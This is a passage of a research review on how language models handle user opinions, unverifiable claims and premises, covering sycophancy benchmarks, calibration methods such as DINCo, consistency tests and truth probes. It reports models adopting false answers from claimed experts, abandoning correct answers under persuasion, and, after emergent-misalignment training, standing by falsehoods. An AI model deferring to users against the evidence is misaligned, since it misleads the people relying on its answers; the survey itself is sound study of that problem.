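BayesSFT almost removed the special treatment of the user, but largely by making the model follow strangers as well. When the researchers sampled five answers per question instead of one, the total shift towards the user rose from 0.505 to 0.774 with BayesSFT, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.344. A single sycophancy score would not distinguish a model that ignores unsupported opinions from one that defers to everybody equally.

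### False answers from a claimed expert

The opinions in those experiments came with reasons. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli (2025) tested user claims backed only by authority. They gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice exam questions, first on their own and then with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician confident that option B was correct. For models that returned token probabilities, they also computed each option's probability before and after the claim.

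| Model | Accuracy | Gave the expert's answer | Switched to it | Change in P(correct option) | Change in P(expert's option) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% → 4% | 94% | 76% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 72% → 18% | 80% | 71% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% → 50% | 44% | 38% | −0.17 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 76% → 71% | 16% | 8% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% → 83% | 11% | 7% | no data | no data |
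| GPT-4.1 | 78% → 76% | 10% | 4% | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 92% → 93% | 4% | 1% | about 0 | about 0 |

The paper's headline figure is how often a model gave the expert's answer, including on questions where it had already chosen that answer unprompted. GPT-5 gave the expert's answer 47 times, but it had already made the same mistake on 35 of those questions. The "switched" column excludes these cases.

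GPT-4 shows the pattern the thesis predicts. Its average confidence was 95% in the false answers it adopted, compared with 87% in its correct answers to the plain questions. The newer models in the table hardly moved. The probability shifts are only roughly comparable between models, because Çelebi and colleagues flattened each model's probabilities by a different amount to reduce overconfidence.

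#### When deferring is right

A real physician's opinion on a medical question is good evidence. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.87 and the expert's option 0.05. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the rule for four-option hints given earlier multiplies the odds of the expert's option by 27. Its probability should rise from 0.05 to 0.59, so the model should switch. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the factor is 4.5 and the probability should rise only to 0.19.

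The model can't check the user's credentials, and in this test the expert was always wrong. A model that ignores every expert therefore gets the best possible score, even if it would also ignore correct advice. To separate sycophancy from proper updating, the test would need experts with a stated track record who are right on some questions and wrong on others, and the same claims made by a third party, as in the work by Atwell and colleagues. Sycophancy would then appear as a larger shift towards a claim when it comes from the user, at every level of reliability, including chance.

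#### Yielding more when uncertain

Çelebi and colleagues conclude that models yield more to authority when they are less certain. GPT-4 gave the expert's answer to 98% of questions about obscure global facts and 43% of those in elementary mathematics. The figures for GPT-5 were 9% and 0%. But GPT-4 also followed the expert on 94% of questions in international law, where it answered 85% of the plain questions correctly. Subject matter is therefore an imperfect proxy for uncertainty. Comparing the model's starting confidence on each question with how much that confidence later changed would be better evidence.

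Bayes' rule requires yielding more when uncertain, so doing so isn't a fault in itself. If an expert who is right 60% of the time favors an option, its probability should rise to 0.60 if it starts at 0.25, but only to 0.08 if it starts at 0.02. In the study by Dies and colleagues described earlier, less stable beliefs moved more under repeated challenges, perhaps partly for the same reason.

### Confidence after a challenge

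Users often argue with a model after it has answered. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small models factual questions, then sent a persuasive reply urging them to reconsider. They computed the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each turn. These are the results on trivia questions:

| Model | Probability of the answer's tokens | Stated confidence | P(True) |
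|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 → 0.264 | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.229 → 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.314 → 0.383 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 → 0.155 | 0.264 → 0.309 | 0.257 → 0.274 |

Calibration worsened on all three readouts and in most of the tests on two other question sets. Llama changed far more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. On average over the three sets, it had abandoned a correct answer in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose. A rise in confidence after a discussion is therefore a poor sign that the discussion helped. People can also deliberately alter prompts to shift a model's stated confidence.

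Zhang and colleagues corrected the confidence with a small separate network that uses the model's internal activations to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. They trained it to match the accuracy of groups of answers at each turn. On the trivia questions, it lowered Llama's second-turn ECE from 0.264 to 0.023. A similar network trained on individual right and wrong answers lowered it only to 0.213.

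This corrects the model's stated confidence but doesn't stop it from changing its answer, so the researchers also used the network's estimates to guide the model's word choice, which improved accuracy after persuasion. However, the network learned how accurate answers were after one particular mix of replies. If users mostly corrected real mistakes, second-turn answers would be more accurate, and a network trained on misleading replies might then report too little confidence.

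## Claims the model cannot check, and consistency among its own answers

A prompt may contain only a claim, with no evidence or opinion about it. If the claim counts as its own premise, E and H are the same statement and P(H | E) is 1, so a model that always reported P(H | E) would be certain of every claim in its prompts. Models don't go that far, but they can be suggestible, meaning that their confidence in a claim can rise merely because it appears in the prompt.

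Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan, a South Korean actor, is. If it is asked in separate prompts whether he was born in 1980 and whether he was born in 1990, the model may give each year a probability of 60%. At most one of the years can be right, so the probabilities should total no more than 100%, but they total 120%.

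Wang and Stengel-Eskin add that this may not be strictly irrational. The two prompts contain different information, because someone chose to ask about 1980 in one and 1990 in the other, and people may tend to ask about years that are right. But if the model starts with 20 equally likely birth years, each has a probability of 0.05, and raising one to 0.60 multiplies its odds by 28.5. To justify that, people would have to be 28.5 times as likely to ask about a year if it were right as if it were wrong. That might be true of users checking a date from a biography, but it can't be true of a researcher who asks about every year in turn, whether it is right or wrong.

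Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the small open model Qwen3-8B for suggestibility by having it produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They measured P(True) for each candidate in a separate prompt and added up the values, counting near-duplicates only once. If P(True) reflected whether the model could answer a question, the total would be near 1 when it could and near 0 when it couldn't. A suggestible model would have higher totals on the questions it couldn't answer.

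Qwen3-8B's mean and median totals were higher for the questions it answered wrongly. Some of those totals were near zero, so the model sometimes rejected all the candidates. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. Many totals for correctly answered questions were also above 1, perhaps because some of the correct answers were guesses.

### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

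Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, DINCo (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), uses these totals to correct a model's confidence. "Coherence" here means probabilistic consistency, not what philosophers measure, which is how well statements fit together.

The method assumes that the confidence a model reports in an answer is its underlying confidence multiplied by a bias, β. It also assumes that β is about the same for all rival answers to a question, because they draw on the same knowledge. If exactly one of the answers is true, the underlying confidences add up to 1, so the reported ones add up to β. Dividing by their total therefore removes the bias:

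corrected confidence = reported confidence / max(1, total)

The maximum keeps the correction from raising confidence when the total is below 1, because the list may then lack the right answer. A small separate model reduces the weight of rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer. DINCo then averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one.

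Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to each of four possible birth years, including 1980. The total is 2.4, so the corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25. If 40% of the model's sampled answers say 1980, the final figure is the average of the two, (0.25 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.325.

When asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*, Qwen3-8B answered "A gun", with a P(True) of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs, and 0.99 to a jar of pickles. The weighted total was 5.91, which reduced the confidence in "A gun" to 0.17. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so the correction lowered confidence in an answer that was nearly right, although the original score did little to distinguish that answer from the alternatives.

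The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of each readout on TriviaQA for the first four models and on SimpleQA for the last two.

| Model | P(True) | Agreement among samples | P(True) divided by total | DINCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
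| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

DINCo had the lowest ECE for every model except Qwen3-1.7B, for which dividing by the total alone worked better. For Qwen3-8B, even agreement among 100 samples was less well calibrated than DINCo with five samples and five rival answers. The method works less well without token probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used stated percentages for GPT-4.1, DINCo's ECE was 0.161 and its AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.750 for agreement among samples.

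Asking for all the candidates and their probabilities in one prompt takes less compute, but Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.341 with that method. A model given the whole list can use arithmetic to make the probabilities add up to 1, which hides the inconsistency that DINCo uses.

DINCo also depends on one of the rival answers being true. If a user asks when a nonexistent actor was born and the model gives four years 60% confidence each, the correction would still leave each year at 25%, even though all of them are wrong.

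### Repeated claims

People tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones. Psychologists first demonstrated this *illusory truth effect* in 1977. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four small models for it. Each model played a social media user reading five feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated the truth of that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

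| Model | Effect of repetition on truth rating | Effect on importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Qwen rated repeated statements as both truer and more important, so repetition may have raised all its ratings. Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its ratings of importance, interest or sentiment, which is better evidence that repetition affects truth ratings in particular. The regression by Bouleimen and colleagues implies that repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings most for statements it initially found implausible, by about 1.6 points for a statement it would otherwise have rated 2 but only 0.1 for one it would otherwise have rated 6.

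Some rise may be justified, because a post is weak evidence for its claim. But the experiment compared five appearances with none, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of reading the statement once. The models were also playing social media users, so they may have been imitating a human bias.

### Confidence in fabrications

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four open models with four to eight billion parameters about real facts and about plausible inventions, such as a made-up syndrome or a conference talk that never took place. The models' stated confidence was moderate when they answered factual questions correctly and highest when they made up an answer. AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so a wrong answer usually had higher confidence than a right one. The models were less sure about things they plainly couldn't know,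 such as what was in the next room.

This reversal depends on the questions. On ordinary trivia, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that stated confidence percentages had an AUROC of 0.79 for Qwen3-8B and 0.77 for Llama-3.2-3B. A small model's confidence can therefore be informative about real subjects even if it is misleading about invented ones.

Mason and Anand got better results from *token entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, its AUROC was 0.757. When a checker could verify only 10% of the answers, using entropy to choose them raised overall accuracy from 75.8% to 81.7%, while choosing the longest answers raised it to 79.2%. But entropy failed on citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones because the models could easily write text in citation format.

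The paper also proves that a model given only the question can't always respond honestly. In one example, the question is what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model should nearly always report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should nearly always decline to answer. The question is the same in both cases, so the model's probability of declining is also the same, and it can't be both low and high.

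A person with the same information would face the same problem. The proof also doesn't rule out good calibration. If one in ten such studies existed, a model could be perfectly calibrated by giving each a 10% chance of being real. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the models were most confident about invented studies.

### Do consistent answers tend to be true?

Anyone can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent without knowing the right answers. But consistent probabilities can be inaccurate, as Zhu and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. For example, a model that gives a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.4 chance of tails is consistent, because the probabilities add up to 1, but inaccurate.

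Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events. They combined each model's answers in ways that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). All four models gave answers that broke the laws of probability in patterns that resembled people's errors. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models mix their evidence about each event with the same prior, which pulls every answer towards 0.5.

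A pull toward 0.5 could also explain totals above 1. Suppose a model reports 0.8p + 0.1 when its underlying probability is p. Ten rival answers with p = 0.1 would each get 0.18, for a total of 1.8. If the pull were stronger on unfamiliar subjects, the totals would be higher there too. But the pull can't explain why Qwen3-8B gave 1.00 to both a gun and a bomb, since 1.00 is as far from 0.5 as a probability can be.

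Under this pull, the probabilities of a statement and its negation would still add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Calibration* with 160 texts, each with three possible labels (for example, one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither). They asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B whether each label applied and, separately, whether it didn't. They put the same questions to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text.

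The probabilities for a statement and its negation had a sum that differed from 1 by an average of 0.064 for Jev, 0.122 for Qwen's stated probabilities and 0.293 for its token probabilities. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Qwen's token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to too little, about 0.74, and Qwen rejected both in 196 of 480 pairs. Suggestibility should make these sums too high, so the low sums show that mentioning a claim doesn't always raise confidence in it. However, Qwen could check these claims against a text, which may have made it less suggestible.

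#### The law of total probability

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether models' answers follow the law of total probability, the rule that gave P(H) = 0.14 in the herbal extract example. Potash gave seven models records such as an inspection log or the track records of several news sources. In separate prompts, Potash asked for the probability of a claim, the probability of a hidden factor (such as whether a source was careful), and the probability of the claim given each state of that factor. Potash then compared each model's direct answer about the claim with the probability calculated from its other answers using the law.

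The table gives average differences in log odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Potash found the persistent part of the inconsistency by asking some questions in three wordings and subtracting the variation between them. The column for this part gives a root mean square over those questions, so it can exceed the average inconsistency. An asterisk marks persistent inconsistency clearly above zero.

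| Model | Inconsistency | Persistent part | Error in direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.50 |

For every model, the more inconsistent answers tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic. If a model answers 0.30 directly but its other answers imply 0.14, the two are 0.97 apart in log odds, so at least one must be wrong by 0.48 or more, though the check doesn't show which. When the two differed widely, Gemini's direct answer was usually the worse one, while Haiku and DeepSeek made larger errors in the answers used to calculate the implied one.

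Inconsistent answers are stronger evidence of error than consistent answers are of accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's inconsistency was only 0.08, but its direct answers were off by 0.34 on average. Some of that error was unavoidable because some records used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. The test also scored answers as if the records were true, so it can't show whether a model would doubt invented ones.

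#### Calibration without consistency

A readout can also be better calibrated than others without being more consistent. Matta and colleagues compared three readouts from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on SimpleQA questions, using a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Agreement among 16 samples had the lowest calibration error, at 0.251, which is still poor. The error was 0.700 for P(True) and 0.778 for stated confidence.

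They then gave the model two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Telling the model who the director is shouldn't make the question harder, so the model's confidence shouldn't fall. But confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers fell on 31% of the questions. Stated confidence fell on only 4.9%, mainly because it was close to 100% on nearly all questions. Methods that reduced calibration error left these drops in confidence unchanged.

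Some of the 31% may not be violations. If the model misidentified the director as someone whose birthplace it could state reliably, giving it the real director's name could justifiably lower its confidence.

### Consistency with neighbouring facts

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then showed the model a conversation in which other AI systems all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%, so perfect agreement among samples didn't mean that the model would keep its answer when other systems disagreed.

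A model is sometimes right to change its answer when other systems disagree, because their answers can be evidence. Suppose the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the rival answer 0.01. Five other systems all give the rival answer, and each is four times as likely to give that answer if the answer is right as if it is wrong. If the five systems are independent, the odds on the model's own answer fall from 99:1 to 99:1,024, a probability of 0.09. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds fall only to 99:4, and the model should still give its own answer a probability of 0.96. Systems trained on similar text probably fall between these two cases.

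In another intervention, the prompt contained only true facts about a rival answer. One question was which queen had founded a hospital in Hawaii with King Kamehameha IV. The model had answered Queen Emma every time, but after reading that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, it answered Queen Victoria. That fact doesn't support the new answer, so support can't explain the intervention's effect. Mentioning a rival may be enough to make a model choose it.

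Xu and colleagues suspected that answers are fragile when the model lacks related knowledge. In the hospital case, it had also denied that people remember Emma as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. Their measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, combines the share of correct samples for the main question, p₀, with the shares for m related questions:

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

If a model always answers the main question correctly and answers three related questions correctly 90%, 90% and 40% of the time, its score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3) = 0.69. Each main question had about eight related questions on average.

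The next table covers only questions the model had answered correctly in every sample. It compares the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. The figures are percentage falls in accuracy when the prompt contained one misleading item, either from other AI systems or from a source such as a blog or journal.

| Model | Other systems, low score | Other systems, high score | Sources, low score | Sources, high score |
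|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

High-scoring answers were more stable than low-scoring ones for all four models, and the gap showed no clear trend with size across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually helped. When Qwen3-30B was under pressure from other systems, this request reduced the fall on its low-scoring questions from 28.8% to 16.0%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects, and it increased the fall on Qwen2.5-32B's low-scoring questions from 25.7% to 31.6%.

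These results are weaker evidence for consistency than the measure's name suggests. The formula uses the right answers to the related questions, so a model whose mistakes all fit together gets a low score. The score measures how much the model knows about a subject, and nobody can calculate it for questions whose answers are unknown. High-scoring questions were also easier and about better-known subjects, so familiarity may explain much of the difference.

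#### Training answers to withstand context

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts it had initially got wrong. After it had learned the answers, they made two copies. They kept the first copy's weights fixed and gave it only the question. They gave the second copy the question after a passage of related or random text, and trained it to match the first copy's probabilities for each answer.

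The trained model answered 93.0% of the questions correctly without interference and 60.6% under pressure. A model trained on paraphrased questions and answers answered 92.4% and 30.9% correctly, and one trained on questions with supporting evidence answered 85.4% and 33.4% correctly.

However, this training, like Liu and colleagues' rule about conflicting passages, could make a model ignore a document that corrects a mistake. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the method to protect false information from correction.

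### Do the laws of probability apply to language models?

All these tests count inconsistency as a fault. *Are language models rational?* objects that this standard may not apply to a model trained only to predict text. People should have consistent beliefs because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions, but such a model learns to represent its training data, which is full of them. If half the biographies give Kang's birth year as 1980 and half give 1990, a model that affirms both may be doing exactly what its training rewards.

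The paper replies that further training can change what a model's internal states are for. If human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes a standard of correctness for those states, and contradictory beliefs can't all meet it. The paper concedes that raters reward what they believe to be true, so a model could learn to match their opinions, including ones that contradict each other.

Applying the laws of probability also requires a definition of how strongly a model believes something. The paper proposes asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probabilities of replies that agree and disagree:

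strength of belief in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

The formula leaves out evasive replies and, according to the paper, wouldn't work for a model that had learned to lie. The question also contains the claim, so it can influence the model's answer. For the model that gives both birth years 60%, the formula counts that influence as part of the belief. Whether the two beliefs conflict then depends on whether being asked counts as evidence.

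Anyone who acts on a model's probabilities needs them to be consistent, whether or not the model has beliefs. Li and colleagues repeat a classic argument that inconsistent probabilities can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone trusts both of the model's answers about Kang and pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he was born in 1980, then another 60 cents for one worth $1 if he was born in 1990. The tickets cost $1.20 in total and can pay at most $1.

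## Whether models keep an estimate of truth apart from the premises

A model that gives the herbal extract a 95% chance of working might still compute a lower estimate internally, closer to the 14% that general knowledge supports. The error would then be in what the model reports, and a researcher who could read the internal estimate would have a measure that the user's premises don't distort. If the premises shift the internal estimate too, reading it would help little.

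### How a truth probe works

A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The probe does not take the text as input. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* compares using a probe to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

To build the simplest kind of probe, a researcher gives the model statements known to be true or false, records the activations at the end of each one, and averages them separately for the true and the false statements. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives a direction. Suppose each statement's activations were only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The direction is then (2, 0), so the second number doesn't affect the probe's score. A new statement with activations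 (2.5, 4) is 0.5 above the midpoint of 2 on the first number, so its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), turns a score s into a probability, here 0.73.

Logistic regression looks for the direction that best separates statements labelled true from those labelled false. Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels, looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A direction that tracks truth would have this property, but so would one that tracks what most people believe.

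A probe that classifies statements well shows that the activations contain something that correlates with truth in the test set, but this could be a property other than truth. One early truth probe's output also varied with sentence length and word frequency, and two early methods failed on negated versions of the statements. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* requires evidence of such use before calling a representation belief-like. Researchers test for it by changing the activations and checking whether the model's later computation changes.

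### Premises that the text affirms or denies

Most early studies tested probes on isolated facts. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put premises before each claim. One set of claims came from school science questions, and the other described pictures the model couldn't see. A science prompt might start with the question of whether New York has its shortest day in December or June, followed by the premise that the statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is correct. It would end with a claim that the answer "June" is correct, or a claim that it is incorrect.

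The researchers presented each claim alone, after premises labeled correct in the prompt, after the same premises labeled incorrect, after unrelated premises, and after premises with scrambled letters. They trained some probes on claims without premises and others on claims that followed premises labeled correct.

Two error scores measure how the model treats a denied premise. Let p₀ be the probe's probability for the claim with no premise, p₊ the probability after the affirmed premise, and p₋ the probability after the denied one. For a claim that the premise supports,

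assertion error = max(0, (p₋ − p₀) / (p₊ − p₀))

own-view error = |p₋ − p₊| / |p₊ − p₀|

A model that accepts what the text says about a premise has an assertion error of zero, because a denied premise gives the claim no support. A model that relies on its own view of the premise has an own-view error of zero, because it ignores whether the text affirms or denies the premise. If p₀ = 0.5, p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.6, the assertion error is 0.25 and the own-view error is 0.75. The two errors can't both be zero if the premise has any effect.

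These results come from logistic regression probes on Llama 2 7B. The error scores are averages over individual items with the extremes removed, so calculating them from the average probabilities would give different values.

| Claims | Probe trained on claims | p₊, supported claims | p₋, supported claims | Assertion error | Own-view error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
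| Science | with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Pictures | without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Pictures | with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

The science premises are true, so a model that relied on its own knowledge would ignore a label calling them incorrect. But when the prompt included that label, the probe trained with premises gave supported claims an average probability of 0.60, down from 0.92. The average for claims that the premises contradicted rose from 0.10 to 0.40, so the probe wasn't just rating every claim as less likely to be correct. This fits the report's thesis, since the activations followed what the text asserted even when the assertion was false.

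A low own-view error isn't enough to show that a model is consulting its own knowledge. The error was low (0.28) in the picture results, but the model had never seen the pictures, so it had no view of its own to rely on. More likely, describing a man with a guitar made related claims look true whether or not the prompt called the description correct, which resembles suggestibility. Readers may also take an "incorrect" caption to be wrong in only one detail.

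Irrelevant premises also changed the probabilities the probes assigned. For the probe trained without premises, unrelated or scrambled text shifted the probability of science claims about as far as the real premises did. For the probe trained with premises, the shift was a little over half as large as the one from real premises. Random letters are not evidence about daylight in New York, so no theory of testimony can justify the shift they caused.

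Schouten and colleagues also found no layer where the probe was unaffected by the premises and still classified claims better than chance, so these probes gave no evidence of an estimate of P(H) that is independent of the premises. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B was more inclined to treat assertions as true than the base version.

To test whether the model uses the direction, the researchers pushed the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B. Supported claims became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and contradicted claims became more probable. The model's internal rating of a premise therefore affects its rating of the claim. But the researchers measured the effect with the same direction they had used for the push, not from the model's answers.

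The four models in the study were two sizes of Llama 2 from 2023 and two versions of OLMo 7B from 2024. All are much weaker than current models, so the finding that no layer keeps an estimate of truth apart from the premises may not hold for newer ones.

### When "factual" and "non-factual" change places

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied a larger and newer model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked it yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then used logistic regression to find the direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. Their margin score adds up how much higher the factual answer scores than the non-factual one across all the questions. A negative margin means the non-factual answers score higher in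 total.

Lampinen and colleagues first fitted a direction to plain questions, but it failed an easy test. When the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, the factual answers scored as non-factual within a few turns. The probe may have been detecting which answer the model ought to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day questions to the training data, so that the probe had to find a direction that still separated factual from non-factual answers under this instruction.

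They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. For questions on the subject of the conversation, the margin turned negative. For general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, it stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

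| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The consciousness questions are weaker evidence, because people dispute some of the answers the study counts as factual. The chakra questions have clearer answers, and the model got all of them wrong. A conversation that Gemma produced had much the same effect as the replayed one. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts.

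Fiction had much less effect. After a story about a civilization inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. This resembles the difference between supposing a premise and asserting it. But the stories also differed from the conversations in that the assistant wrote about others and never made the claims in its own voice.

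The internal ratings could also change back. When Gemma read an argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the assistant took each side. In the chakra conversation, one extra turn in which the assistant criticized its earlier replies moved the margin partway back but didn't make it positive.

### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) reached a different result in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models role-play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that people of the time believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light, and another 120, on similar topics, that people of the time would have rejected. They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from earlier work and scaled the scores so that false statements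 averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

With only a prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character, but the probe scores changed little. Scores for the false beliefs of the period rose slightly relative to those for other falsehoods, but stayed closer to false than to true.

Further training had larger effects, which depended on the method. The table compares training on a character's answers to questions, a more thorough procedure called Open Character Training, and training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, which makes a model behave badly in general (*emergent misalignment*). In the behavioural tests, the researchers inserted a false statement as if the model had said it, then either challenged the statement or asked a question that depended on it.

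| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Stood by the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because its probe score covers falsehoods that deny or praise historical atrocities, while its behavioural results cover a wider mix of statements. Even so, a model can speak fluently as Darwin while a probe of its activations still classifies Darwin's errors as false, and it usually abandons those errors when someone objects.

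The probe seems to measure plausibility as well as truth. After the model was trained on a character's answers, false beliefs from the character's period scored 0.43, up only 0.05. This implies that they started at about 0.38, far above the average for ordinary falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood. They did check whether the probe was simply detecting what the character would say, and found that the direction separating statements a character would endorse from those it would reject was almost perpendicular to the truth direction.

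The conflict with Lampinen and colleagues may arise because a prompt to play Darwin is open pretence, like the story about the sun, whereas the chakra conversation shows the assistant making the claims as itself. Opposite day doesn't fit this explanation well, since the pretence there was open too and the simple probe still reversed. Where the probes read the activations may be a weaker explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn. The studies also used different models and different kinds of question, so only an experiment that varied one of these differences at a time could show which explains the conflict.

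### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

The work on belief stability by Dies and colleagues, described earlier, helps predict which beliefs will change. On average, beliefs about city locations held up against 88% of the other statements, compared with 71% for beliefs about what drugs treat and 74% for word definitions. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

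The link between stability and behaviour is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for how much more the less stable beliefs moved under challenge was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. Dies and colleagues also use a three-valued logic in which "Given x, P" can't be more probably true than P alone if the ratings are consistent. Their measure therefore shows how much other statements lower confidence in a belief, but it shows little about how much a user's premise might inflate that confidence.

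### What moves when a probe moves

One interpretation of these results is that the model's estimate of truth itself changes. Two results support this. In the chakra conversation, the model's answers changed along with its activations, and in the intervention on Llama 2, the rating of a premise affected the rating of a claim. Such a change can be correct, like the rise from 0.14 to 0.33 in the worked example. But most of the strange claims about chakras came from the assistant's own turns, which give a model no new evidence about the world, so its accuracy on the subject shouldn't have fallen to zero.

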